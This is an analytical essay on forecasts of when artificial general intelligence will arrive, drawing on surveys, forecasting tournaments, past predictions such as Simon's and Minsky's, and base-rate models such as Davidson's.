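Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized a distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone answers 2 + 2. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone works out 17 × 24. Some AI researchers have loosely compared System 1 to neural networks and System 2 to programs that use symbols and logic. They include Francesca Rossi, Grady Booch (who made the pizza bet with Marcus) and their colleagues on an IBM team.

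*Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) describes a talk Kahneman gave in January 2017, ten months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a leading champion at the board game Go. He called Go a game of intuition and said that AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. He found this remarkable because he thought intuition was much harder to program than logic.

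Almost four years later, on 23 December 2020, he explained how much the comparison leaves out. He was speaking at *AI Debate 2*, an online event that Marcus moderated and helped to organise. He said that everything non-symbolic the mind does belongs to System 1, but that System 1 is not itself non-symbolic. In the transcript in HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities*, he points out that System 1 includes knowledge of language, since intuitive thoughts come to people in words. Most importantly, it holds a representation of the world. People are surprised by abnormal events immediately, without thinking, so System 1 must already represent what would have been normal. He therefore placed common sense and the understanding of causes in System 1, not System 2.

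The two statements are compatible, because a feel for good moves in Go is only one of System 1's many skills. But the later statement is awkward for anyone who hopes to create general intelligence by attaching a logic program to a neural network, because the logic program will not supply common sense if common sense is part of fast, automatic thinking. Marcus would agree that neural networks need a better model of the world, but Kahneman's account gives less support to Marcus's view that explicit rules are a large part of the solution. The computer scientist Luis Lamb nevertheless cited Kahneman's two systems in favour of neurosymbolic AI at the same event. Kahneman was describing the mind and did not recommend any particular way to build a machine.

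### How soon?

Several of Kahneman's remarks touch on timing, but none of them is a forecast of AGI.

| When | Where | The nearest he came to a date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | NBER conference | People should imagine what AI might be like in fifty years |
| November 2018 | Interview with Tyler Cowen | If AI keeps developing faster than expected, things will happen "relatively quickly" |
| May 2021 | *Observer* interview | AI is clearly going to win, and how people adjust is a problem for his children and grandchildren |

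Kahneman mentioned fifty years to convey that the field was young, not to estimate how long AGI would take. In the *Observer* interview he said "I have learned never to make forecasts", but a few sentences later he said that AI would clearly beat human intelligence and that it was "not even close". He contradicted himself a little, unless he meant that he knew AI would win but not when.

Kahneman's main argument is that if the brain is a physical machine, another machine should in principle be able to do whatever it does. This can't be used to estimate a date, because it would be equally true whether building such a machine took ten years or three hundred.

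Kahneman judged the speed of AI progress mostly by his impression that it kept exceeding expectations. His example was Go, which people had expected to take another ten years. He told the conference that it had taken eight months, according to the rough transcript in Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*. One game is weak evidence, and Cowen offered driverless cars as a counterexample. He said they were ahead of expectations from ten years earlier but perhaps behind those from two years earlier, because the last 1% of situations was so difficult. Kahneman replied that this was a technical problem he couldn't evaluate.

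As a psychologist, Kahneman was more interested in when a machine would have common sense. In 2018 he thought nobody would claim that even the most sophisticated programs understood what they were talking about. He added that machines without human senses or the ability to act on the world could not be exactly like people. Most definitions of AGI do not require them to be.

Kahneman thought that people would be slow to see the change coming. He told Adams that they find exponential growth almost impossible to grasp because they have lived in a more or less linear world, as the spread of Covid-19 had just shown. If AI is improving exponentially, dates that people choose by intuition will tend to be too late. But Kahneman said only that AI was "possibly" developing exponentially, and a finding about human intuition can't establish whether it is.

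## How wide is the disagreement, and what is it about?

AI researchers disagree with one another far more than the typical researcher disagrees with the typical superforecaster or AI safety leader. In 2023, the middle 70% of researchers gave dates from 2030 to 2073 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median dates for whole groups range only from 2028 to 2050, excluding forecasts of full automation of labour (FAOL).

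### Within one group

The researchers' dates come from the raw answers that Adamczewski lists. The table covers the half of the sample that Grace's team asked to name a year and shows how long they thought it would take to reach a 50% chance.

| Milestone | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 years (2030) | 20 years (2043) | 50 years (2073) |
| FAOL | 20 years (2043) | 70 years (2093) | 200 years (2223) |

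Everyone in a given row answered the same question, in the same format and the same month, so differences in wording can't have caused this spread. The spread was also wide among people who gave probabilities. Their estimates of the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th.

Some experts may have understood "every task" differently. But they also disagree widely about much more concrete questions. When Grace's team asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Murphy and colleagues asked the Forecasting Research Institute's panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

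The typical expert on the panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If two people have ranges that wide and medians of 2045 and 2055, their forecasts mostly overlap, so comparing only the medians overstates their disagreement.

### Between groups

The table compares the main forecasts. Where it lists a single year, the group gives an even chance that AGI will arrive by then.

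| Who | What they were dating | When | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | FAOL | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
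| Superforecasters (same institute) | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Samotsvety | AI that passes for a well-informed person with access to experts | January 2023 | 2041 |
| AI safety leaders | AI that could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025, physical ones included, better and more cheaply | February 2026 | 2033 |
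| Heads of leading AI companies | AGI, with no shared definition | By 2025 | 2026 to about 2030, without probabilities |
| AI Futures Project | Automation of all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Marcus | A machine as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person | About 2023 | 2053 to 2093, as others report it, without probabilities |

Some people who neither build AI nor work on its risks also give early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expect AGI-like systems within a few years. These respondents are not AI specialists, so their answers mainly show how widely the early dates have spread.

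Formal models don't resolve the disagreement either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the median date was 2052 from a model based on the brain's computing power and 2064 from one based on copying a brain in software. A model that counted the insights still needed gave a date after 3000. Each model calculates its date from guessed inputs, and people disagree about those too.

### Separating the causes

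The next table compares forecasts that differ mainly in one respect, to estimate roughly how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. The dates are published, but attributing each gap between them to a single cause is an inference.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A harder test | The two Metaculus questions, July 2026 | 4 years |
| "Every task" or "every occupation" | HLMI and FAOL, December 2024 | 56 years |
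| Asking for a year or for a probability | HLMI, October 2023 | 17 years |
| Date of asking | HLMI, October 2023 and December 2024 | 5 years |
| Superforecaster or subject expert | The institute's AGI question, spring 2026 | 3 years |
| Membership of the AI safety community | Safety leaders and the expert panel, 2026 | Up to 17 years |
| Individual belief | Middle 70% of researchers on HLMI, 2023 | 43 years |

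These gaps overlap and come from different people, so they can't be added up.

The wording of a question seems to affect forecasts more than how much it requires AI to do. One of the safety leaders said their dates would be only one to three years earlier if the question covered just computer jobs. By contrast, the 56-year gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) seems to come mostly from how the questions were framed. Whether a question includes physical work may still matter more to people who expect slow progress, since they have less reason to think AI will quickly solve robotics.

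The date of asking is hard to correct for because opinion doesn't move steadily, or even always in the same direction.

The comparison between the safety leaders and the expert panel is the best evidence of how estimates depend on who is asked. Both groups named years, and they answered within about three months of each other. Each group's definition was stricter than the other's in some respects. The safety leaders had to consider physical jobs, but only enough of them to reach 90% of all jobs, while the panel could ignore physical work but had to consider every other occupation and predict its colleagues' agreement. Most of the 17-year gap therefore probably comes from who was in each group. This explains why people with early dates are found together, but not why they hold those dates.

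Forecasts vary little by profession. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, while AI experts gave 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%.

No comparison isolates the effect of incentives on forecasts. Company heads give dates only a few years earlier than safety leaders do, but safety leaders have a stake too, since their work seems more urgent if AGI is near. Large technology firms spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues treat as an implicit forecast. They warn, however, that the firms spending the most often make the boldest claims, and that a firm may spend heavily just because it fears a rival will reach AGI first.

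Much of the remaining disagreement, which is about the world, comes from three disputes. Some of the predictions below are inferred from each side's arguments rather than taken from its published forecasts.

### Whether scaling is enough

Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from adding computing power to broadly the present kind of model, with some help from AI in research. A second camp thinks deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough on its own. Its members' dates range from the 2030s, if a few better algorithms would be enough, to the 2050s or later, if the missing parts are fundamental.

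Yann LeCun belongs to the second camp. He argues that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory experience of it, and the ability to plan. He proposes a different design that would learn by observing the world and forming abstract representations of it. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. A decade from then is 2034, eight years earlier than the 2042 date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2024.

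LeCun and Marcus both think an important idea is missing, so the difference between their dates depends mostly on how quickly they expect someone to find it. Measurements of current models provide little evidence of how soon that will happen.

Training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Supporters of scaling expect further increases to keep improving performance on unfamiliar, open-ended problems. Sceptics expect those improvements to stop and to resume only after someone changes the basic design. The results may be hard to interpret, because each side can credit a new system's performance to the factor it already favoured, whether compute or design.

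### Whether AI research speeds itself up

In 2023 Grace's team asked researchers about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate for the chance of a dramatic acceleration was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years.

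Those questions were about what happens after HLMI, but the earliest AGI dates depend on progress speeding up before HLMI, while AI still can't do everything. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed described roughly this path. One of them, at a leading AI company, said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research). Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet argue that diminishing returns or more basic limits will prevent an intelligence explosion.

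If the first group is right, AI should do a growing share of research, and progress should stay fast even when computing power grows more slowly. The critics would expect people to still be needed to choose experiments, and each improvement to take more research than the last. METR's findings at Anthropic support the first group's view so far, but they cover only one company over a short period.

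This dispute affects the late end of a forecast much more than the middle. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder were about two years apart, but the years by which they were 90% sure it would arrive were about forty years apart.

### Whether success on tests carries over to real work

Projections of AI's economic effect by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek differ 25-fold, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Both accept that AI is already useful, but they disagree about whether it will overcome its present weaknesses in complex, context-dependent work, where most economic value lies.

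Acemoglu's argument starts from the differences between tasks. An AI system that writes fluent marketing copy can do a real job, but copywriters are only about 0.17% of the American workforce, while health care workers such as nurses and home health aides represent roughly 18% of GDP. The example understates what AI can do a little, because a system that writes good copy can also do parts of many other office jobs. Still, success at writing is weak evidence that AI can do a nurse's work.

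People who trust the tests expect systems with high scores to take over whole jobs soon afterwards, with less and less human checking. Doubters expect AI to get top scores on one test after another while employers still need people to decide what work should be done and notice when it has gone wrong.

Much of this disagreement is about AI's effects rather than when it will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much each source of disagreement contributed to the spread in experts' economic forecasts. Beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy mattered more than beliefs about how fast AI would progress. The dispute over effects directly affects AGI dates only when the definition refers to real jobs, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does. Metaculus instead uses tests that a system could pass without doing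 any job.

### How much of the spread is noise?

Kahneman's way of measuring noise from the spread alone also works for AGI dates, although nobody knows the right one yet. For two researchers picked at random from the 2023 survey, the typical difference is about 85% of their average wait for HLMI and about 97% for FAOL. One might say 13 years and the other 32. The underwriters in his insurance example differed by 50%. (These are rough calculations from the percentiles given earlier, and they assume that the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve.)

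Whenever HLMI arrives, at least 15% of those researchers will have put their 50% date more than two decades before or after it, because no year is within 21 years of both 2030 and 2073.

But the underwriters were all pricing the same cases from the same information. AI researchers have different evidence from one another, so their forecasts should differ. Someone who has used an unreleased model may reasonably expect AGI sooner than someone who sees robots drop objects every day. Averaging their forecasts uses what both of them know, and pressing them to agree first could lose some of it. The 85% is therefore an upper limit on the noise, and nobody knows how far below it the true figure is.

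The effect of question format can't come from differences in knowledge about AI, because Grace's team assigned the formats at random and the two halves of the sample should have had much the same evidence. Yet one half put HLMI twice as far away as the other, a gap not much smaller than the factor of about 2.5 between two typical researchers.

People may also answer the same question differently at different times. Doctors, psychologists and weather forecasters sometimes change their judgement of a case when they see it again without any new information. A survey team could test whether AI researchers do the same by asking them twice within a month when they expect AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeated a question about AI's impact, but it asked nine months apart, and there was plenty of news in between that could have changed people's minds.

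A narrow spread of dates, such as the safety leaders' (the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036), does not prove accuracy. Agreement can also be partly accidental. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that panellists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects often gave very different reasons. Some attributed the building of data centres to a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring.

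### What happened when forecasters debated

If different evidence caused most of the disagreement, people who spent months sharing it should end up close together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, in four stages of deliberation. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. When the forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, the groups gave these probabilities:

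| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts in the question's own field (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

After the discussion, the experts still thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. These estimates don't show how much the discussion had narrowed the gap. The groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were also far apart, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

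The tournament was an imperfect test of debate because it also covered other catastrophes, so forecasters could spend only part of their time on AI, and because very few experts answered the AGI question. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement came from how people weighed the evidence, since they had plenty of time to share what they knew.

The two groups have since come much closer. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures implied roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 among superforecasters and by 2050 among experts. The experts' figure is close to what it was in 2022, while the superforecasters' has about doubled. The questions and participants differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the AI systems released after 2022 seem to have changed superforecasters' minds when experts' arguments had not.

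## How accurate have past estimates been?

The founders of AI expected machines to match people by the 1980s or 1990s, which was far too early. Most forecasts from 2024 and 2025 about the next few years of AI progress have underestimated its speed. Nobody can score an AGI date that is still in the future, so the evidence comes from dates that have passed and from smaller milestones, such as test scores and open problems in mathematics.

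### Sixty years of dates

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true after 39 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, which means by about the mid-1990s.

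Simon and Minsky knew the field as well as anyone, but their predictions were not typical. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The failed predictions are also less damning than they seem. Until AGI arrives, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past must have failed, and this would be true even if AGI arrived next year.

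Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but the times between the predictions and those dates were suspiciously similar. Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

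One explanation for this clustering is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, while the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them from death. They rejected this theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

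Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts do no better than anyone else, relied on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database they used had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. Experts who gave an argument therefore counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

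Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, another copy of Grace's post, gives the results:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
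| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "other people", but the samples were tiny. Among AI researchers outside the AGI field, the preference is weak, since a 15-year range would contain a sizable share of almost any set of forecasts.

The comparison with failed predictions is also weak. A 1970 prediction that AI was sixty years away could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to be ones that gave shorter timelines.

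It can also be rational to keep saying "twenty years". A constant 3.4% chance of AGI each year amounts to an even chance within about twenty years. Someone who believes this should still say twenty after ten years without AGI, if nothing else has changed their mind. Open Philanthropy observed in 2016 that the median forecast had moved back by about one year per calendar year, which fits this kind of belief and wishful thinking equally well.

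Researchers' estimates have since moved closer, but several of the main ones are still in the familiar range of about 20 years away. In December 2024, the AI Impacts respondents put high-level machine intelligence 18 years away. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters and experts gave conditional medians for AGI of 21 and 24 years away.

There is better evidence that published predictions are biased towards early dates. Exciting predictions are more likely to appear in print, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* describes a quick comparison in which survey answers were up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people. This is a good reason to trust surveys more than collections of quotations. AI Impacts concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative, which is a reasonable verdict on the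 old record.

### The mathematics that arrived early

AI Impacts also asks researchers when AI will solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In the 2023 survey, the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median in December 2024 was about 2054.

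Here too, researchers' date for one task was inconsistent with their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They expected machines to do every task by 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in finite time. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, which two of the four versions of the problem permit (Mint, *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*). About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and OpenAI took another 17 to translate it into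 Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

The proof passed that computer check when its Lean code compiled as expected, and mathematicians seem to agree that the result is correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The Clay institute has not finished its own process. The 166-page paper is so badly written that mathematicians have learned little from it.

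The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the prize process "deliberately unhurried". The rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait. In early December 2026 the institute had not proposed an award, according to *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a report by the Estonian outlet ERR Novaator. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. The result is already very likely to be right, but a forecaster who requires the prize as proof will have to wait until at least late 2028.

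It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, with AI tools of their own. Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. If their idea did reach OpenAI's agents, the system solved an easier problem than the announcement suggests. (On 20 November the two men published a different result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.)

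On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, volunteers had compiled it, run several independent proof checkers and compared its statement with the accepted one. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Alpöge chose the approach, though he says Claude "far outpaced" him.

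The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late if OpenAI's proof counts as AI's own work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel an easier question, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The Riemann proof seems to qualify, whether or not OpenAI's does. The panel's median forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd, who is on the panel, said 7% by the end of 2027.

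If a single event that forecasters thought 10% likely happens, that is only weak evidence of bad forecasting, because about one in ten such events should happen. The Brier score still penalizes the forecast heavily, at 0.81 compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. It would be more worrying if the same forecasters also underestimated how soon other events would happen.

### Test scores, revenue and self-graded forecasts

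Past estimates have mostly been accurate. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by the panel and by himself with what had happened by October 2026. Most of the forecasts date from August 2025 or later.

| Measure | Most forecasters | His forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Below 32% | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
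| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

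Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier.

He gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed test scores would rise in a straight line. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% gains two points, but if it later doubles from 10% to 20%, it gains ten, so a forecaster who expects another two points each time will guess far too low. Kahneman's remark that people struggle to grasp exponential growth fits this error well.

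Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

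The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast depended heavily on when people answered. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then reported 24% for its o3 model, which already exceeded the median forecast people had given for a year later, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. People who answered after the o3 result gave much higher numbers. They extrapolated well from a jump that earlier respondents had not predicted.

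*AI 2027*, a scenario that critics considered wildly aggressive, has been fairly accurate so far. Todd cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. At that pace, something the scenario puts at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between about March 2028 and early 2029. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

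The AI Futures Project and Todd are both grading their own work, and both have argued publicly that AGI may come soon. Anyone can check the test scores and revenue figures they use, but they decided which forecasts to include and how to combine them, and an estimate such as "70% to 90% as fast" depends heavily on those choices. Todd reports his failures plainly, including the 7%. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

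### Forecasts that came too early

By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the bold public predictions it lists and marked four as missed. The site names no authors and uses language models to cross-check its verdicts, so its grades should be treated with some caution.

The oldest miss is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. His advice was plainly bad, but the headcount is a less direct test of his forecast, which was about how well software would read scans. Hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software beats them at that task, because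 the job includes other work and a doctor has to take responsibility.

Elon Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The site marks both as missed. Musk's forecast failed under almost any definition of "smarter", since AI that year still made mistakes that few adults would make. Amodei's is harder to grade because he did not make clear whose code he meant.

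Grading a forecast as simply right or wrong can mislead, as the one success on the list shows. The list credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's system did. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance at 16% or more, while the researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both had thought a gold medal unlikely.

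Todd believes company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. This is compatible with the site's harsh scores, because the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. As of April 2025, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had predicted AGI within five years. Stretching that forecast by up to three times would move it to between 2030 and 2040. This correction is crude, and nobody has tested it on forecasts longer than a year or two.

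### Why a good score may not carry over

Epoch AI found that people with short AGI timelines and people with long ones scored about the same on the 2025 questions. If that holds more generally, we will learn little about which group is right about AGI from scoring their forecasts of next year's benchmarks, even if the scoring is perfect.

Suppose two forecasters both expect time horizons to double every four months until 2028. One thinks AI with a one-year horizon could do nearly all cognitive work, and the other thinks it would still lack something nobody knows how to build. They will make the same forecasts for 2027 and get the same scores, although their dates for AGI may be thirty years apart.

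Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein suggested a more general reason in 2009. Klein admired the intuition of experienced firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of confident experts. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition when two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough that the cues an expert notices really do predict what happens next.
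- The expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Fire commanders can learn from experience because burning buildings behave in fairly consistent ways and a commander who misjudges one finds out within minutes. Stock pickers also get feedback, but prices are so irregular that they can learn little from it. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence doesn't help to tell these cases apart, because people can feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn.

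Forecasts of next year's test scores partly meet the conditions. Scores have followed fairly steady curves, and forecasters learn within a year how wrong they were. Todd says he had corrected both of his errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive meet neither condition. AGI has no precedent, and a researcher who forecasts 2045 won't clearly know for years whether that was right. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

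Armstrong and Sotala considered a longer list of conditions in which experts do well, such as repetitive tasks and problems they can break into parts. Only one condition clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that people expect them to make some errors. But Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters could improve their chances by splitting the problem up, building explicit models and making interim predictions that others could check. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) likewise concluded from case studies that models do better than expert judgement. The AI Futures Project works in roughly this way, though its models still depend on guesses.

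The usefulness of interim predictions depends on what is still needed to build AGI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is progress that comes from plenty of work and money, and insight, which is a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, as with the release date of a video game, but insight is much harder to predict.

### The outside view

People who plan a project usually underestimate how long it will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 55. People tend to imagine the steps they know about and leave out the illnesses, mistakes and extra work they can't foresee.

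Kahneman had made the mistake himself on a team writing a school textbook in Israel. Everyone on the team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one colleague how similar teams had done, and the colleague, who had just given the same estimate as everyone else, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Their own team took eight. Kahneman called their first estimate the inside view because it came from the details of their own project, as opposed to the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out.

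People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. This tendency, called the planning fallacy, is a good reason to add time to dates from the heads of AI companies. It applies much less to outsiders, and most of their recent forecasts were too late.

An outside view of AGI also needs a set of similar cases, and there is no obvious one. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a method that uses very little information. It treats each year of AI research since the field's founding workshop in 1956 as one attempt to build AGI. Before the first attempt, the forecaster assumes a chance of success of 1 in k. Each failure then lowers the estimated chance for the next year. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

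m / (k − 1 + n + m)

Davidson thought k should be between 100 and 1,000, and he preferred 300. He chose these numbers by considering how often people had succeeded at other ambitious goals, such as developing new technologies and proving famous conjectures. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, n will be 70, with 24 years left until the end of 2050. With k at 300, the chance of AGI by 2050 would then be 24 / (299 + 70 + 24), or about 6%.

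| Assumed chance in the first year | Implied chance, in 1956, of AGI within 50 years | Chance from 2027 to 2050 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 25% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 12% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 14% | 6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 3095 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. The top row uses a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which is absurd here because it would have made AGI almost certain by 2006. The other rows are all defensible, but their chances for 2050 differ sixfold, and seventy years of failure hardly help to choose between them. With k at 300, those years lower the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions should barely affect a forecast for 2050.

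Counting years also gives 1960, when only a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried counting research effort and computing power too. Both have grown quickly, which gives the coming years more weight. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, compared with about 4% from counting years alone.

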